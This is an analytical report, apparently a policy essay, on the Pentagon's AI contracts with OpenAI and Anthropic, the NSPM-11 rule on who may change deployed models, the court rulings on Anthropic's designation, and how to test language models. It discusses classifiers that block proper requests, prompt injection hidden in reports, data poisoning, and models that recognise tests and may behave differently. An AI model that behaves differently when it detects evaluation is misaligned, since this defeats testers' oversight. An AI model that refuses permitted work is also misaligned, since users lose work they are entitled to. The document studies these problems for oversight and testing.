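The original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' "private information". This left room for monitoring under some constraint, and arguably for monitoring information that anyone can buy, since that may not count as private. The wording added on 2 March forbids using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of US persons or nationals. In a second sentence, the Department "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with personal data bought commercially.

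Purchased data was a point of contention. The Atlantic reported that Anthropic's talks failed because the Department still wanted to analyse bulk data on Americans, which could include their search histories, movements and card payments. The lawyer Charlie Bullock thought the new wording on surveillance seemed a significant improvement, but others found several ways around that wording.

The most serious objection concerns the word "intentionally". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, agreed that the text was better but thought the government could "drive a truck through" that word. For example, foreign intelligence law bars agencies from intentionally targeting people in the United States, but agencies still collect many Americans' messages "incidentally", because foreign targets write to Americans, and they have searched those messages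 afterwards. Similarly, an analyst could ask a model to find suspicious patterns among everyone who passed through an airport, and the model might report on thousands of Americans even though nobody set out to watch an American. A ban on reckless or negligent surveillance would cover more of these cases.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something that continues over time. The Department could therefore argue that a single question, such as who had gone to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York, is neither. "Surveillance" has a technical meaning in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) that excludes the analysis of commercial data. Carson also found it odd that the text records what the Department "understands" instead of stating what the limitation prohibits.

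The Department would struggle to argue that purchased data is never covered, because the second sentence names such data explicitly and courts usually avoid interpretations that leave part of a contract with no effect. The objection about unintended surveillance is stronger, because both sentences cover only intentional or deliberate acts. The term "U.S. person" leaves another gap, since FISA's definition covers citizens and permanent residents but not, for example, an engineer living in California on a work visa.

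OpenAI responds that it is "confident" mass surveillance cannot happen, given its safety stack, the contract language and existing law. The published clauses do not define the disputed words. Definitions elsewhere in the contract could strengthen or weaken the ban. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, said that later provisions weaken earlier ones "all the time".

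OpenAI says the NSA and similar agencies would need a separate agreement, which Altman called "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). No published clause excludes these agencies, so it is unclear whether the exclusion is binding and whether it covers the intelligence staff of an ordinary military command, who do similar work.

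### Laws as they stood at signing

A limit that depends on law and policy could disappear when the government changes them. OpenAI says its contract addresses this by referring to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today" and requiring that use of its systems stay within those standards even if the rules later change.

The published text supports this claim only in part. It dates one policy, citing the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date. The surveillance clauses refer to "applicable" laws and directives, which would normally mean those in force when the Department uses the system. The text cites FISA as an act "of 1978", but that is the year Congress passed it, and Congress has amended it many times since. An unpublished clause may fix all these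 rules in place, and OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing it.

The issue became practical in June, when President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. OpenAI could cite the date in its contract if the new version required less testing, but the published wording would give it a much weaker argument if the change reduced human control.

### What OpenAI could do about a breach

OpenAI says that if the government violated the terms, "we could terminate" the contract, though it does not expect this to happen. Tillipman questioned whether it could. Under ordinary government contracts, a supplier usually cannot stop work because the government has broken a term. OpenAI's position may be better. According to Jack Poulson, who writes about military technology contracts, the Department's 2025 awards to OpenAI and Anthropic were "other transaction" agreements, which are outside the standard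 procurement rules. OpenAI may have negotiated wider termination rights, but these agreements are also exempt from disclosure in the main public database of federal spending.

Even a clear right to terminate would be hard to use. OpenAI would have to detect the breach, prove it from secret records and risk paying heavy damages if a court disagreed. Vaguer wording would increase that risk. A company that thought it had a 60% chance of winning would probably complain privately and continue the contract.

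Termination is also far too severe a response to most breaches. OpenAI would be very unlikely to withdraw its models from every classified user because one analyst ran an improper search. A contract could provide smaller remedies, such as suspending one unit's access, requiring a report to an inspector general or allowing an independent audit, but the published clauses include none of these.

### Anthropic's explicit exclusions

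In late 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions as part of a planned deployment on GenAI.mil. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. By January its policy for the Department already allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which would have applied even where the law permitted those uses.

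The table below applies the different terms to three invented uses, all of which are assumed to be lawful.

| Use | "All lawful purposes" alone | OpenAI's published clauses | Anthropic's two exclusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mapping the daily movements of millions of Americans from purchased data | Allowed | Forbidden if deliberate | Forbidden |
| Searching purchased data for one American's trips | Allowed | Probably forbidden, though the Department could dispute it | Probably allowed, because it is not mass surveillance |
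| A weapon that selects and attacks targets alone, in line with Department policy | Allowed | Allowed by the weapons clause, though OpenAI says its cloud hosting rules it out | Forbidden |

OpenAI's amended wording on surveillance is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because it also covers surveillance that is not on a mass scale. The large difference is on weapons, where Anthropic's exclusion would survive any change in Department policy, while OpenAI's clause depends on that policy.

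Anthropic's terms had problems too. There is no obvious threshold at which surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance. Anthropic's limit on weapons was firmer than OpenAI's, but Anthropic could not check compliance because it could not see what the Department did with Claude. OpenAI says it can verify compliance with its own terms. A contract with explicit exclusions and the access needed to check them would be stronger than either.

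The two sides may have been near a compromise. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### What cleared staff can do

Under OpenAI's agreement, engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". The Intercept reported that, under the contract of 27 February, the engineers will work alongside government employees to set up and use the system. The contract also allows the Department to place them in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region.

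An engineer in such a headquarters can learn things that no classifier records. She may hear what a batch of routine-looking searches is for, or notice that officers approve the model's target lists without reading them. She can also correct a bad setup, warn users about a known weakness and explain why the model refused something. But because her job is to make the system useful to the people around her, she will probably want to fix a refusal that annoys users, and she may be reluctant to report the users themselves.

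The researchers are better placed to provide oversight, if they have the necessary powers. In military usage, a person "in the loop" usually has to approve an action before it happens. OpenAI has not said that its researchers approve anything. It says they will "help improve systems over time", which describes maintenance more than control. The published terms do not state how many researchers there will be, which records they may read or whom they would tell about a suspected breach. The researchers also depend on the government for their clearances and for access to each programme, so the Department could keep them away from its most sensitive uses without breaking any published clause.

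The answers to these questions might be in the contract's "System Oversight" section, which is fully blacked out. Publishing even its subheadings would let readers see whether it covers OpenAI's oversight of the Department, the Department's oversight of OpenAI, or both.

Employees who ask awkward questions may also create trouble for their company. In his memorandum justifying Anthropic's designation, Michael complained that the company's leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Department that the company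 had no objection. An OpenAI researcher who knows this history has a reason not to raise a concern they are unsure about.

All four of the 2025 agreements also provide for companies and the Department to exchange information outside any single operation, through briefings on military missions, joint exercises and company forecasts of the risks from future models. These exchanges could help developers design more realistic tests. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and that she would prefer independent assessment. Her objection also applies to cleared staff, since OpenAI's employees would be checking on both the company's product and its largest military customer.

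### Who may change a deployed system

OpenAI's defence of its contract depends on being able to change its safeguards, and it claims "full discretion" over the safety stack. A rule issued three months after OpenAI signed seems to contradict this. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

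The rule covers what a company is able to do, so a company could break it without ever changing the system. It is also unclear whether the approval condition applies to every action in the list or only to modifications. If it applies only to modifications, a company should not be able to disable a system even with permission. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a summary for the public, applies "prior approval" to all of these actions. It also omits the word "materially", which would extend the rule to minor changes. The memorandum does not define a material modification.

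Agencies are to enforce the rule "through contractual clauses or other means". The memorandum did not change OpenAI's agreement, and it is unclear whether the Department has since changed it. If a company repeatedly acts against the policy, agencies must end its contracts and its work as a subcontractor, as far as the law allows. They can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers. A company would therefore probably not lose its contract over one faulty update, but it might lose it over a long dispute about safeguards.

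The rule also weakens OpenAI's remedy for a breach. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* interprets the rule as stopping a company from withdrawing a deployed model on its own. OpenAI might still have a right to end the contract, but doing so would not stop the forbidden use if the Department must be able to keep the model running.

### A classifier update that blocks a mission

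Suppose an intelligence team at a combatant command sends the model 500 requests a day to match phone numbers from captured handsets with travel records. Many of the numbers are American because the handsets' owners have relatives in the United States. OpenAI's researchers discover that their classifier misses attempts to trace Americans when a user splits the work into small searches, so they train a new version. The day after it is installed, it blocks 60 of the team's requests. Suppose 55 of these were proper and the other five were one analyst's attempt to trace Americans with no connection to the mission.

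If OpenAI has full discretion, it can install the update without asking, and the team learns of it when the model stops answering. The commander complains to the embedded engineers, and OpenAI decides whether to loosen the classifier, restore the old one or keep the update as it is. Its researchers may not know which searches have legal approval, and the mission is delayed while they find out. The Department can move the work to another supplier's model if one is ready. But the update also stops the five improper searches, even if the commander would have preferred not to know about them.

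Under the memorandum's rule, OpenAI has to submit the update first. Officials can test it on the team's recent requests, find the 55 wrong blocks and ask for a better version before anyone is affected. Such testing is good engineering practice regardless of who makes the final decision. But officials can reject the update, in which case the old classifier will keep missing the improper searches. The person who rejects it might belong to the organisation whose searches it would have blocked. OpenAI could not respond by switching off the model, because that would prevent its use.

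The rule seems to apply to classifier updates, because the memorandum covers AI systems and a filter that stops 12% of a team's requests has degraded the system for that team. OpenAI might argue otherwise, since such an update leaves the model unchanged, but that argument seems weak.

The two rules are compatible before deployment, when OpenAI can decide what safeguards it is willing to offer and the government can decide whether to accept them. The rules conflict after deployment if OpenAI wants a change that the Department refuses, or if the Department wants to remove a safeguard that OpenAI considers essential. Tillipman identified the same problem within the February contract, asking which provision takes precedence if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. The published clauses do not specify which one does.

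OpenAI and the government could start each new classifier with a two-week shadow deployment and agree in advance on how many false alarms are acceptable. After the shadow deployment, an officer outside the affected team could override a block in an emergency, and OpenAI's cleared researchers would see every override. The government would keep the final say over the mission, and OpenAI would learn if officers were using overrides to get around a red line.

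The rule would have changed less for Anthropic, which had no control over a deployed Claude model. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could change a model only by training a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the Department tested before approving it. The Department expelled Anthropic, and the main supplier replacing it claims to have the control over deployed models that the memorandum forbids.

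*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz. Nguyen thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what the system may lawfully do. He wants Congress to write the limits into law. Horowitz welcomes the memorandum's emphasis on accountable commanders, but doubts that people will trust this White House to respect the checks that such accountability needs.

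### Two rulings on Anthropic's designation

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. Both cases concern how far the government may go in acting against a supplier that insists on limits. Anthropic did not ask either court to make the Department accept those limits.

The San Francisco case concerned a law that lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert them. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. Judge Rita Lin wrote that the law targets covert acts and hacks, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also dropped its warning that Anthropic might shut off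 Claude during an operation, and argued only that the company might "poison" a future update.

Lin also found serious faults in the procedure. The Department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with the company. Hegseth also failed to give Congress the required explanation of why milder measures would not work. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling also went against Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company, but it left the Department free to stop buying Claude.

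The America First Policy Institute agreed with Lin that national security cannot end judicial review, but objected that she gave too little weight to what the Department must be able to demand from a supplier that missions depend on. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

Anthropic's other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law defines a supply chain risk more broadly, as one that "any person" might create, not only an adversary. After Lin's ruling, the government told the appeals court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The court had already refused in April to suspend the designation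 while it considered the case. It was unwilling to manage how the Department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Department's view that continued use of Claude was a national security risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the main reasons. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing operation abroad. In the majority's view, the president and the secretary must decide how to balance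 the competing risks.

The two courts disagreed about the Department's motive and procedure as well as the statutes. Lin saw retaliation for public criticism, but the majority in Washington found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential. Lin also found that the company had no fair chance to respond before the penalties took effect, while the majority found that it had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest its exclusion.

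Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, apparently arguing that Anthropic does not meet the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that she argued Anthropic does meet it, but that was the majority's position, so the Clearinghouse probably left out a "not".

The majority counted the restrictions inside the model, as well as those in the contract, in the Department's favour, which matters to every supplier with working safeguards. OpenAI's refusals and classifiers will also sometimes stop a lawful task, although OpenAI is in a safer position because it accepted "all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic refused. Still, a company deciding how strict to make a classifier now has to consider that a few badly timed blocks could help the Department justify excluding it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026),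 from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the three judges or the full court. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

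## How a system is tested before use

The Department of War uses test and evaluation to establish what a supplier's model does, how well it does it and at what risk. Developmental testing comes first, while engineers are still building the system and can fix faults cheaply. In operational testing, real users then try the whole system under realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees this later stage and reports on it to the secretary and Congress.

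The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out DOT&E's method for testing AI. It covers a system's whole life, from the choice of data to monitoring in service, but does not cover the models in this dispute.

### The exclusion of generative AI

Paragraph 1.1.b of the manual excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. Generative AI means programs that produce new text, images or code, so the exclusion covers frontier models. DOT&E wrote the manual mainly for supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck". Under the manual, testers should still plan for "hallucinations", which its glossary defines as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", but the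 manual gives no method for measuring them.

The exclusion was easier to defend in 2024, a year before GenAI.mil opened. By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026).

The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, includes changes up to 10 July 2026 and shows none to this manual, so the exclusion was still in place then. There seems to have been no public sign of a new version since, but one may be coming. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, DOT&E promised to "reexamine and overhaul" its test policy, guidance and manuals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also noted plans that month to revise the policies for testing weapon systems. Writing the procedures that are missing, according to paragraph 1.1.b,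 would be harder than deleting the paragraph.

The paragraph does not forbid testing language models, and the Department's general rules on operational testing probably still cover some systems that contain them. But testers have no agreed procedure, and a program manager who skips a step breaks no rule in the manual. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work after "months of security testing". Such tests presumably concern data protection and, like an Impact Level approval, do not establish that the answers are right. The Department may also have run operational tests of language models without publishing them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of October 2026, describes a branch of the Department's AI office that compares uses of AI with existing policy to find gaps, and paragraph 1.1.b is an obvious gap.

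### Four sets of data

The manual is still the best starting point for testing a language model, because most of its steps would make sense for any AI system. It begins with data and requires four sets, which would work as follows for a program that finds tanks in photographs.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | The program learns from these photographs; testers may not use them to judge performance in operations | Developers, with access for testers |
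| Validation | Developers check how well the program is learning and adjust its settings | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Developers and testers measure what the finished program can and cannot do | Both |
| Independent test | Testers measure how well the program copes with realistic photographs it has never met | Testers only |

The independent set must not share any items with the others. It must represent real operations, using existing scenarios such as those for defence planning, and allow for faulty inputs. It must also include situations that differ from the training data. If all the training photographs show tanks in a desert, the independent set might include tanks in snow or under camouflage nets.

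Developers who know the test photographs can unintentionally fit a program to them. If they train twenty versions and keep the highest scorer, part of its score is luck with those particular photographs. Withholding the independent set from developers prevents this. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a civilian counterpart, a platform from the government's standards institute that will grade models on "exclusive data".

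A secret test set becomes less useful over time if testers report a score after every attempt, because developers slowly learn what scores well on it. The manual therefore suggests enlarging the set over time and writing the planned growth into the test documents.

### From the model alone to the system in service

Testers may start by measuring the accuracy, precision and recall of the model on its own, though the manual makes this step optional. If the model flags 120 vehicles in a set of photographs as tanks and 90 of them are tanks, its precision is 75%. If the photographs contain 100 tanks in total, its recall is 90%. The manual has no general pass mark, so each program has to set its own.

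Testers must test the model inside the whole system, because a program that worked well in a laboratory may fail on a drone if the camera shakes or if engineers compressed the model to fit a smaller computer. They must also work out the consequences of errors, since missing a tank matters less if a second sensor would find it than if a convoy is about to drive past it.

The next step is to test the system with its operators. Testers check whether operators can predict what the system will do, understand why it did it, and recognise when it is outside the conditions it was built for. They also check whether operators react in time to unexpected behaviour and whether the instructions are adequate. A system could do well on every technical measure and still fail this test if operators trust it too much.

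Tests that simulate attacks must cover data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, in which an enemy disguises an input to fool the model. They must also cover attempts to question the model for information or extract what it holds. The list of required tests does not explicitly include instructions hidden in documents, which are the main danger for a language model that reads intercepted email, but these could count as evasion.

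Testing continues after the system enters service. The program manager has to set criteria for when to run new tests, and testers must look for "data drift", a gradual change in the inputs, such as when an enemy repaints its vehicles. Testers also have to support ways to monitor the system, disengage it and return to an earlier version if it performs badly.

### What the 2025 guidebooks add

The Department's developmental testers published two guidebooks in 2025, which offer advice rather than rules. The first, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), explains why testers cannot test many AI components exhaustively. The components' outputs are unpredictable, can change with a small change in the input, and depend on the training data in complicated ways. Frequent changes to the system also make it harder to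 generalise from any one test. The guidebook covers language models briefly but leaves the testing of generative AI to future editions.

If exhaustive testing is impossible, someone has to judge whether the available evidence is enough. The second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), recommends organising that judgement as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. The argument starts with one broad claim, which is divided into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test.

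For a drone that carries supplies, the broad claim might be that it will not injure anyone on its route. One smaller claim would be that it returns to base if it loses contact, and the evidence could include flight tests, simulations and an analysis of its software. The team also has to list "defeaters", facts that would make the argument fail. For example, an enemy who jams the radio might also jam satellite navigation, so the drone could not find its base. The team must then either show that the drone can navigate another way or narrow the claim to places without jamming.

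Assurance cases take a lot of work, and according to the guidebook, it is hard to calculate how much confidence a finished one deserves. A team that wants to field its system may also write a persuasive document that lists only the defeaters it can answer. An independent reviewer assigned to find others would help.

The guidebook also proposes certifying a system one task at a time, much as people earn qualifications during training. Testers could certify the supply drone for daylight flights over open country but not for flights over a town. They can also plot failures over time and extend the curve to estimate when the system will be good enough for the next task. These forecasts need care because most of the statistical models behind them don't account for changes in the environment.

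The guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". A chatbot that summarises reports is one of these, so the guidebook's methods apply to it only by analogy. The Department's manual and two guidebooks contain much sensible advice on testing AI, but all three leave out the kind of AI that most of the Department's people use.

### Why language models strain these methods

Summaries are harder to score than the output of a system that detects tanks in photographs, because a report can have many good summaries. Testers therefore need rules for what counts as an error and qualified people to apply them. Using a second language model as the judge is faster, but its mistakes distort the result. Suppose 2% of summaries contain a serious error, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly fails 3% of the good ones. The measured error rate would be about 4.7%, more than twice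 the true rate. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) recommends juries of human experts for summaries and other tasks that need judgement. O'Brien was a chief evaluator for the US Army and now works for a defence contractor.

A user may mistype a name, use unit slang, assume something false or ask about an event that the documents do not mention. O'Brien suggests deliberately testing each of these cases, including questions whose right answer is "no" or "I don't know", because training on human feedback can make models agree too readily. Ten such features, each present or absent, give 1,024 kinds of request, so testers have to choose the combinations that matter most for the mission.

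Because a model's answers vary between tries, O'Brien would also repeat some requests to check whether the quality changes as well as the wording. Ten different summaries are fine if all ten are acceptable, but if two leave out a warning of an attack, whether an analyst sees the warning depends on chance.

New versions arrive before testers can finish testing the old ones, and results from one version are only a rough guide to the next. Claude Fable's improvement on the strict test of easy questions between versions 5.1 and 5.2 shows that a small update can change performance a lot. The next update could make the model worse at some military task. O'Brien advises building a test that staff can repeat after every update.

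Access to training data is another problem. The manual requires program managers to give testers this access, and calls for contracts to cover the trained model itself. Frontier developers normally treat both the data and the model as trade secrets. Without the training data, testers cannot check whether it included their questions and answers, which would inflate the model's score. However, the Department can write questions about recent classified reports, which could not have been in any commercial model's training data.

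A model is harder to test when it recognises the test, as Anthropic's newer models did in the company's simulated incidents. It may behave better or worse in real work, so finding no problems in an obvious exercise is weak evidence of how it will behave in an operation. Testers can make exercises more realistic and mix test requests into ordinary traffic, but a capable model may still notice.

This testing needs skilled people, and the Department has lost some of them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff cuts in 2025 reduced DOT&E's capacity for oversight and left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. The office acknowledges in its *Test and Evaluation Resources* that measuring the risk of AI systems will take more expertise in software and data analysis.

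### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is small, this is close to *e*^(−*np*), which equals 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial.

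To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4,700 trials in total. This is because the chance of at most one failure in *n* trials, with failure rate *p*, is roughly *e*^(−*np*)(1 + *np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 4.74.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
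| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

These numbers are large when people have to do the grading. If each member of a three-person jury spends ten minutes on each summary, grading 3,000 summaries takes 1,500 hours in total, or about 37 working weeks split among the three. The developer may well have released a new version by the time they finish.

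Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they plan 3,000, see one failure and then extend the test to 4,700, they make a bad system more likely to pass. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials would pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. A strict test also rejects many good systems. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures would pass more good systems, but it costs more.

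The formula also assumes that each trial is independent and comparable with the others. O'Brien warns that earlier prompts in a conversation can influence later ones, so testers should start a new conversation for each trial. Results can also be related when questions share a document. If testers ask 100 questions about each of 30 reports, a model that misreads one report may get many of the questions about it wrong. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results on the same report, the 3,000 questions are worth only about 275 independent ones. A run with no failures would then indicate a failure rate below about 1.1%, not 0.1%.

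Trials prove even less when they differ from real use. Suppose 5% of the reports that reach a headquarters are poor scans, and the model makes a serious error on 2% of those scans. The scans alone would cause one serious error in every 1,000 reports, but a test that used only typed text would not reveal this, however many trials it included. The 95% limit allows for chance in which trials are drawn, but not for drawing them from cases that don't represent real use. It also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, whereas an enemy who finds a trick that works will use it repeatedly.

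### A readiness case for a summarising tool

The invented example below applies these methods to a tool that drafts summaries of intelligence reports. The claim at the top of the case should be narrow:

*At one headquarters, analysts who use this version of the tool to summarise typed reports in English work faster than they would without it and make no more serious errors, provided that an analyst checks every draft against the originals.*

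A serious error is one that could change a reader's decision, such as a wrong name or place, an invented source or a missing warning. The testers collect 630 bundles of recent reports, each about a different event, and do not show them to the developer. They then set the following thresholds before anyone sees a result.

| Smaller claim | Measure | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool's drafts are mostly sound | A jury of analysts checks 630 drafts | At most 11 have a serious error, so the rate is below 3% with 95% confidence |
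| Analysts catch bad drafts | Testers plant 200 serious errors in 1,000 practice drafts | Analysts catch at least 120 |
| Analysts do better with the tool | 42 analysts each write 15 summaries with it and 15 without | At most 6 of the 630 aided summaries have a serious error (below 2%), no more than without the tool, and the work takes at least a quarter less time |
| The tool resists planted instructions | Specialists hide 630 instructions in reports | At most 2 change a summary |
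| The safeguards keep it to permitted work | Testers mix 300 forbidden requests with 630 proper ones | The system stops or reports at least 285 forbidden requests and refuses at most 6 proper ones |

The first three thresholds are consistent with each other. If 3% of drafts contained a serious error and analysts caught 60% of these, about 1.2% of finished summaries would be wrong, which is within the limit. But analysts may catch fewer errors in real work than in the practice drafts. One in five practice drafts has a planted error, which keeps analysts alert, but in daily work they might see one bad draft a fortnight and stop looking for errors.

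The user trial is the most important part because it tests the claim directly. It should run for three weeks, with each analyst writing two summaries a day, and include night shifts and tight deadlines. The juries should not know which summaries the tool helped write. In a partial precedent from military medicine, more than 200 clinicians and analysts compared three language models for the Department, as Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*.

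The comparison with unaided work is imprecise. If about 1% of summaries had a serious error both with and without the tool, a trial of this size could only rule out the tool raising that rate by about one percentage point or more. Some analysts are also more careful than others, so testers learn less from 15 summaries by one person than from 15 by different people.

The case also needs a stop condition. Each week a jury checks a random sample of 100 finished summaries, and the headquarters suspends the tool if four or more have a serious error. If the true error rate is 1%, this will cause a false alarm about once a year. If the rate rises to 5%, each weekly check has about a three-in-four chance of catching it. The headquarters also suspends the tool as soon as anyone finds that a planted instruction has changed a finished summary.

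A new version of the model would have to pass the first test again before analysts used it. At ten minutes a draft, this would take each jury member about 105 hours. A change in how the tool is used also requires new evidence. The claim does not cover reports that are in Arabic or poorly scanned, so the testers would add trials on those before extending the certificate.

These thresholds are judgements, and another team could reasonably choose different ones. Writing them down lets people argue about the 2% limit before the trial, when nobody yet knows whether the tool will meet it.

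### Why the same evidence would not support targeting

Suppose the tool passes every test and an officer proposes using it to recommend targets. An error rate just under 2% may be acceptable for summaries, since readers can question them and analysts can issue corrections. At the same rate, a list of 200 targets would include about four wrong ones, and a strike on a wrong target cannot be undone.

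The jury behind the 2% figure checked whether the summaries were faithful to the reports, not whether the reports were correct. For targeting, testers would have to compare the tool's recommendations with what was really at each location, in trials that included decoys, outdated reports, people with similar names, and civilians close to military equipment.

The evidence about checking would not apply here either. Analysts in the trial had the original reports in front of them and time to read them. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target does not have that, and may catch far fewer than 60% of the errors. Testers would have to measure that officer's performance using the real screens under real time pressure.

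Testers would also need to run many more trials. If commanders accepted no more than one wrong target in 10,000, the system would have to complete about 30,000 trials without a failure. Nearly all of these would have to be simulated, since DOT&E says live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". Testers would first have to show that the simulations match the results of live tests, and an enemy could still behave in ways that no simulation included.

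The tool could also come to be used for targeting without anyone proposing it. For example, an analyst might use it to list everyone named in forty intercepted messages, and another office might then use that list to choose people to attack. The tool would still be doing only what its certificate allows. To prevent this, the certificate should also cover what readers may do with the summaries, and someone should periodically check where the summaries go.

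## Who approves a system, and how fast

Several officials approve a language model for military use, each deciding on different things at a different stage. For a summarising tool like the one above, none of them seems to have a duty to decide whether the answers are accurate enough.

| Stage | Who decides | What it covers | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government review before release | Nobody; testers report flaws to the developer | Dangerous abilities and security flaws | How well the model does military work |
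| Release | The developer | Whether the company accepts the risks of general use | Whether the model suits a particular mission |
| Authorization to operate | An official responsible for the system's security | The security risk of running it on a government network | Whether the answers are right and the refusals work |
| Senior review | Senior defence officials, in two rounds | The design and testing of an autonomous weapon | AI that only gives advice |
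| Use in an operation | The commander | Whether to rely on the tool for this task | Whether anyone has tested it for this task |

### From the developer to the commander

Before releasing a model, its developer usually tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computers, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The published results normally cover the public version, so they are a poor guide to a version tuned for government use.

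The government may examine a model before the public gets it. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the NSA decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models" and sets up a way for developers to submit them for independent review before release. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the purpose as finding flaws in time to repair them. Submission is voluntary, so developers can release a model without this review. The NSA knows what military users need, but it is not a disinterested reviewer because it is part of the Department of War, which wants new models quickly.

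The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's civilian standards institute, also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It focuses on abilities that could threaten national security, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping with biological or chemical weapons. A model could pass a chemical weapons test by giving no useful help with nerve agents and still be poor at summarising intercepted messages.

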